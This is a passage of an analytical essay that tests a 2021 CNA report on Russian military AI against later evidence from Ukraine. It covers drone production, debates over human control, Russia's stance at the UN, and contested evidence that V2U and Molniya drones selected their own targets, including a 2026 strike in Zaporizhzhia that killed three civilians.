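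Aerial drones did much better. Russian drones had flown more than 23,000 missions over Syria by July 2018, and Russia had over 2,000 drones by 2021. They proved valuable for finding targets in Ukraine, but Ukrainian defences destroyed so many that gaps opened in Russia's aerial coverage. Russia also still lacked long-range combat drones. CNA wrote that Russia "may be turning to Iran" and took this as a sign of fundamental problems in acquiring useful combat drones. Russia later used Iranian-designed Shahed drones in large numbers.

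In 2022, ordinary Russian units also relied heavily on the DJI Mavic, a small Chinese consumer camera drone. They used Mavics to scout, direct fire and drop munitions. Volunteers bought many of the drones and trained the operators.

### An AI department and a drone branch

The MOD announced in April 2021 that it would set up a department for AI, and confirmed its creation in August 2022. The department was to introduce AI into weapons development and coordinate projects spread across the ministry, its research institutes and the arms industry. CNA thought the department might play a central part in setting policy, and that existing projects would probably report to it.

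A single office can require common data formats and stop several institutes from working on the same image-recognition program, but it can also add a layer of approval. The office was solving the 2021 problem of too many uncoordinated projects while soldiers at the front were short of simple drones.

Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, proposed a separate branch for drone units, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in December 2024. One of its senior officers said in November 2025 that it had been formed. Ukraine had created its own equivalent in 2024. The Russian branch operates drones of every kind, most of them flown remotely by people, so its creation shows how important drones have become but is little evidence of how much AI they contain.

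### Prototypes and mass production

Budget figures supported CNA's judgement that Russia was better at prototypes than at mass production. Because production kept falling behind, the MOD typically failed to use about 250 billion rubles in advance payments, and perhaps 5 percent of the defence budget rolled over every year, so money was not the main constraint.

The first months of the war fit this judgement well. Russia had displayed heavy combat drones and armed robots for years, but had too few or none when it needed them. It still kept exhibiting new ones. In August, while Russian troops were flying Mavics, the MOD's ARMY-2022 arms fair had a full line-up of robotic and uncrewed vehicles.

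Later developments fit it badly. Bondar describes drones, such as the Molniya, that civilian engineers and volunteers began building in garages. The state waited to see which designs worked in battle, then funded those, standardised them and had them mass-produced. Makers quickly adapt successful airframes for reconnaissance, strikes or carrying supplies. Bondar also cites an official production target of 130,000 "large-scale" drones a year, though a target doesn't show how many were built.

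CNA attributed the production problem to missing components, which accounts for both outcomes. An Okhotnik needs a jet engine, a stealthy airframe and secure data links, and a delay in any of them holds up the whole aircraft. A cheap drone needs only a simple frame, a battery, a motor and commercial electronics, and if one supplier fails, a workshop can often buy a similar part elsewhere. Sanctions have made these purchases more expensive but haven't stopped them.

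The judgement was therefore right about the kind of weapon that fills much of CNA's appendix, but too broad as a statement about Russia. It also attributed the good prototypes to the wrong developers. Bondar found that Russia integrates AI most successfully in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers, because they have more data and more chances to test their software. The 2021 report mostly covered ministries, state corporations and design bureaus, and it could not have included the garage workshops, which did not yet exist.

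## Human control and autonomous drones

In December 2020 Vladimir Putin told an AI conference that AI would never replace people, and called AI systems "faithful assistants" that humans must ultimately control. A month later General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's academy, wrote in a military journal that the move from human control towards greater autonomy was inevitable and that Russia had to plan for it. CNA found both views in the Russian debate, but no agreement on where to draw the line between them.

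### What officials meant by control

Yuri Borisov, then a deputy defence minister, argued in 2018 that new technologies won't work without humans because humans create them. This doesn't follow, since humans also create sea mines, which work without an operator. Other Russian military writers made a better argument for keeping commanders, saying that AI lacked the training data to come up with the resourceful, high-risk solutions that a good officer finds.

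Zarudnitsky predicted a shift from controlling robots to "setting tasks" for them. Vitaly Davydov, deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, said in 2020 that robots would gradually replace soldiers because robots act faster and more accurately, but that a person would set the task and keep control.

Putin's and Zarudnitsky's positions may therefore be closer than they sound. Both could accept an officer ordering a machine to destroy any tank in a certain valley. Whether that officer is still in control when the machine picks the tank is an open question. CNA found no answer in Russian military thinking, and the MOD's loose definition of a robotic system didn't supply one. The ministry already seemed to be planning for robots that would act independently. CNA thought the sense that such robots were inevitable came from Russian beliefs about what the United States and China intended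 to build.

### The crew inside the Dead Hand

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed or cut off the country's leaders. Analysts think Russia still uses it. As CNA describes it, the system works roughly like this:

1. The authorities switch it on during a crisis, when they think a nuclear attack is likely.
2. Sensors look for signs that an attack is under way.
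3. If the leaders can no longer act, a human crew checks the sensor reports against the authority the leaders gave it in advance.
4. The system then orders Russia's nuclear forces to launch.

Perimeter also gives leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, as long as they know that retaliation will happen anyway.

CNA sees the crew as a sign that Russia prefers semi-automatic systems to fully automatic ones. That preference is reasonable for nuclear weapons, where a false alarm could end in the country's destruction, but it is weak evidence of how Russia would treat a drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive. The crew may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. It would be out of contact with its leaders and might know little beyond the sensor readings, so it might have no way to tell if they were wrong.

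### Russia's case at the United Nations

States discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Russia attended every meeting on the subject from 2014 until September 2020, when it stayed away after trying to postpone the session to 2021.

Russia's delegates opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. They argued that a ban might also cover useful civilian technology because nobody had agreed on a definition, that existing humanitarian law already covered such weapons, and that the talks were premature because the weapons were "as yet non-existent". The last two arguments are hard to reconcile, since it is difficult to know whether current law is adequate for weapons nobody has seen.

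Russia accepted "meaningful human control" as a possible basis for agreement, though CNA doubted that states could settle what "meaningful" meant without politicising it. Both Russia and the United States opposed binding rules, but CNA judged that only Russia was unwilling to cooperate even on working out definitions, although its first objection had been that there were none.

In December 2024, Russia joined Belarus and North Korea in voting against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that 166 states supported.

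### What CNA expected

CNA's analysts wrote in 2021 that Russia did not yet appear able to build the fully autonomous vehicles that the Advanced Research Foundation had in mind. But they expected Russia to keep experimenting, and swarms were one of its main aims.

A swarm is a group of robots that solve a problem together, dividing the work among themselves. Russian officers wanted swarms for fighting in cities and hunting submarines, among other tasks. In the Kavkaz-2020 exercise, Russian forces "pooled" several types of drone into one group, but CNA couldn't tell whether this was a swarm or just several drones flying at once.

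The drone maker Kronshtadt planned a large combat drone called Grom that would command up to ten small jet drones called Molniya ("lightning"), which would scout, strike and take over one another's tasks. In 2023 Kronshtadt brought in another company to develop swarm software, and a year later Grom was still in development. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. Bondar found no public evidence that Russia had ever used a swarm of this kind, and Ukrainian soldiers couldn't confirm that it had.

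Loitering munitions, which search or wait over an area and then destroy themselves by striking a target, were a better indication of how the war in Ukraine would be fought. Azerbaijan had used them in 2020 alongside other drones and ground troops to defeat Armenian forces in a few weeks, and the Russian MOD took note. Rostec announced that Russian forces had tested two Russian models, Kub and Lancet, in Syria.

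### Why jamming moved decisions on board

A remotely flown drone usually depends on a radio link, which carries video to the operator and commands back, and on satellite signals, which it uses to determine its position. Electronic warfare can cut off both. One solution is to connect the drone to its operator by a long fibre-optic cable, but the cable's weight reduces the drone's range and payload. The other is to have onboard software do some of the operator's work.

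That software can do three quite different jobs:

| Function | What the software does | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Keeps the drone on course, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images | A human, before launch |
| Lock-on | Follows an object in the camera picture, even after the radio link fails | A human, during the flight |
| Independent target selection | Searches for objects of certain kinds and picks one to attack | The software |

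A weapon can have a lot of freedom in one of these and none in another. Avangard, a Russian hypersonic nuclear weapon, doesn't choose its target, but its chief designer says it calculates its own path before launch and that even the Russians launching it don't know the route.

Lock-on is the function Russia has used most widely. According to Bondar, basic AI is standard on every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap attack drone unrelated to Kronshtadt's Molniya. The operator picks a target, and the software tracks that patch of the image by its contrast and movement, without identifying the object in it. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone continues the attack. Under the Pentagon definitions that CNA used, this is a semi-autonomous weapon because a human selected the target.

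People can easily mistake lock-on for greater autonomy, as the Lancet drone shows. One operator said in an interview that an AI feature called "Ira" "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, also reported hits on fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones. But Ukrainian specialists told Bondar that the flight path in footage of one such strike looked more like a human was steering to the end. Before the final approach, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects the target and passes its position to the Lancet.

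### The V2U

Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, mainly because of the V2U, a small attack drone. The V2U carries a warhead of up to 3 kg and has an estimated range of 40–60 km, or over 100 km with a petrol engine. A reconnaissance version lands by parachute.

Ukrainian specialists have examined intercepted V2Us. Those from June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have had at least some contact with them in flight. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. They could navigate without satellites and had enough computing power to run software that recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

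The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could steer the later drones or call them back. It is weaker evidence that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone flying to preset coordinates doesn't need a modem either. The case that they did therefore depends on their software and how they behaved.

In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar takes this as evidence that the drones selected their target autonomously and made decisions as a group. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so the seven in May may have had them too. If so, an operator could have seen the gathering and redirected the drones.

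Coordination between V2Us is even less certain. Observers have described six or seven of them flying in formation at different heights, scattering when air defences hit one and then regrouping. The drones have distinctive markings on their wings, and Bondar infers that they may use their cameras to recognise one another. If this is right, V2Us have some of the abilities of a swarm without the constant radio traffic that Kronshtadt's design needed.

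Bondar also writes that the V2U recognises things by contrast, shape and motion, without really classifying what they are. Such a drone could pick a target on its own but be unable to tell an army lorry from a civilian one.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The drones were Molniyas, but Ukrainian investigators concluded that these ones did more than lock on. The New York Times reported their findings in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence:

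- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
- Its onboard computer held images of the terrain, which it could use to stay on course.
- Its code showed what kinds of target its developers had trained it to recognise and attack.

As with the V2U, the missing antenna and the radio silence show only that nobody was flying the drone. The important evidence is the code, which the investigators could read because the Russians hadn't encrypted the computer.

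Investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the software then picked the exact target there, perhaps a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also says that operators had directed it towards a specific target.

Whether the weapon was autonomous is therefore debatable. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that engages a "specific target group" chosen by a human. If an officer chose this petrol station and the software chose only which tank to hit, the drone arguably fits that definition. If it would have attacked any suitable object along the way, it was autonomous. The published accounts don't show which was the case. Russia's complaint at the UN about definitions has some merit here, but its claim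 that such weapons don't exist is much harder to defend than it was in 2017.

The headline of Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) could also suggest that the software chose the three victims. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments across the area. The deaths are evidence that using such a weapon in a city is dangerous, but not that a machine decided to kill people.

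Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. The Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computer in each, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Insider and CNN Brasil retell the Times report, so they don't confirm it independently.

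Some support for the claim of autonomy predates the strike. On 3 July the Ukrainian news site DSnews quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser and radio specialist known as "Flash", as saying that Russia had begun using autonomous AI Molniyas in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. Before the strike, Ukraine had also found a drone with a camera and a computer but no antenna. Officials therefore did not invent the claim afterwards to explain the deaths.

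It is less clear that the strike was the first of its kind. The Insider describes the deaths as the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from a drone of this kind, and Dubow says more cautiously that it "may be the first case" of Russia using one. Three months earlier, however, Bondar had written of civilian casualties from the V2U. The accounts don't necessarily conflict, since "casualties" can mean injuries, but which strike counts as the first depends on how much proof of autonomy one requires.

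### Is Russia ahead of Ukraine?

In September 2026 Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser, said that Russia had moved ahead in AI drones. The admission is notable coming from the Ukrainian side, though someone who wants his own side to spend more on a technology has a reason to stress the enemy's lead.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests. It says both countries are experimenting with several models and until now had used machine vision on a large scale only for lock-on. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing its autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, which suggests a smaller effort than the mass use Beskrestnov described in July.

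The public evidence is also lopsided. Ukraine publishes what it finds in recovered Russian drones. Ukrainian drones that fail over Crimea end up in Russian hands, and much less is known about what is inside them. A comparison based on published findings from wreckage will tend to make Russia look further ahead than it is.

Russia seems to be ahead in documented use of autonomous drones, partly because it was willing to try an experimental weapon over a city full of civilians. Its lead reflects the risks it accepts at least as much as the quality of its software. Nothing published so far shows that Russian target recognition is better than Ukrainian, or how often either side's drones choose the wrong target.

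### From workshops to state contracts

Garage builders in what Russians call the "people's defence industry" built the Molniya as a cheap substitute for weapons like Lancet. Reports of its use at the front began in May 2024. When the state took up mass production, it put a company called Sudoplatov in charge. The drone's range grew from 30–40 km to as much as 80 km in the second model.

According to Bondar, the first Molniyas cost about $300 each, and a reconnaissance version with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000. A Lancet costs around $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost $11 million, compared with $20 million for the Lancets. These figures cover launches, not hits, so they don't show which weapon did more damage for the money.

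Volunteers also taught soldiers to use drones. Project Archangel, which the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022, opened training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied parts of Ukraine, and has trained thousands of people. In August 2025 it agreed to help the arms maker Kalashnikov choose independent developers' designs for mass production. The MOD set up its own drone unit and training centre, Rubicon, in August 2024, partly by absorbing experienced volunteer units.

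In 2021 CNA described military AI as an effort that the MOD drove and directed, and was unsure whether private companies would join it. The Molniya, however, began with civilians. CNA was right that developers depend on the state, because they still need its money to get a design out of the workshop and to the front in thousands. But they depend on it much less for the original idea.

Keeping humans in control is harder when small teams change a drone's software whenever jamming gets worse, because each change can automate a little more of the operator's job. Putin's principle that people must stay in charge doesn't specify which of those changes go too far.
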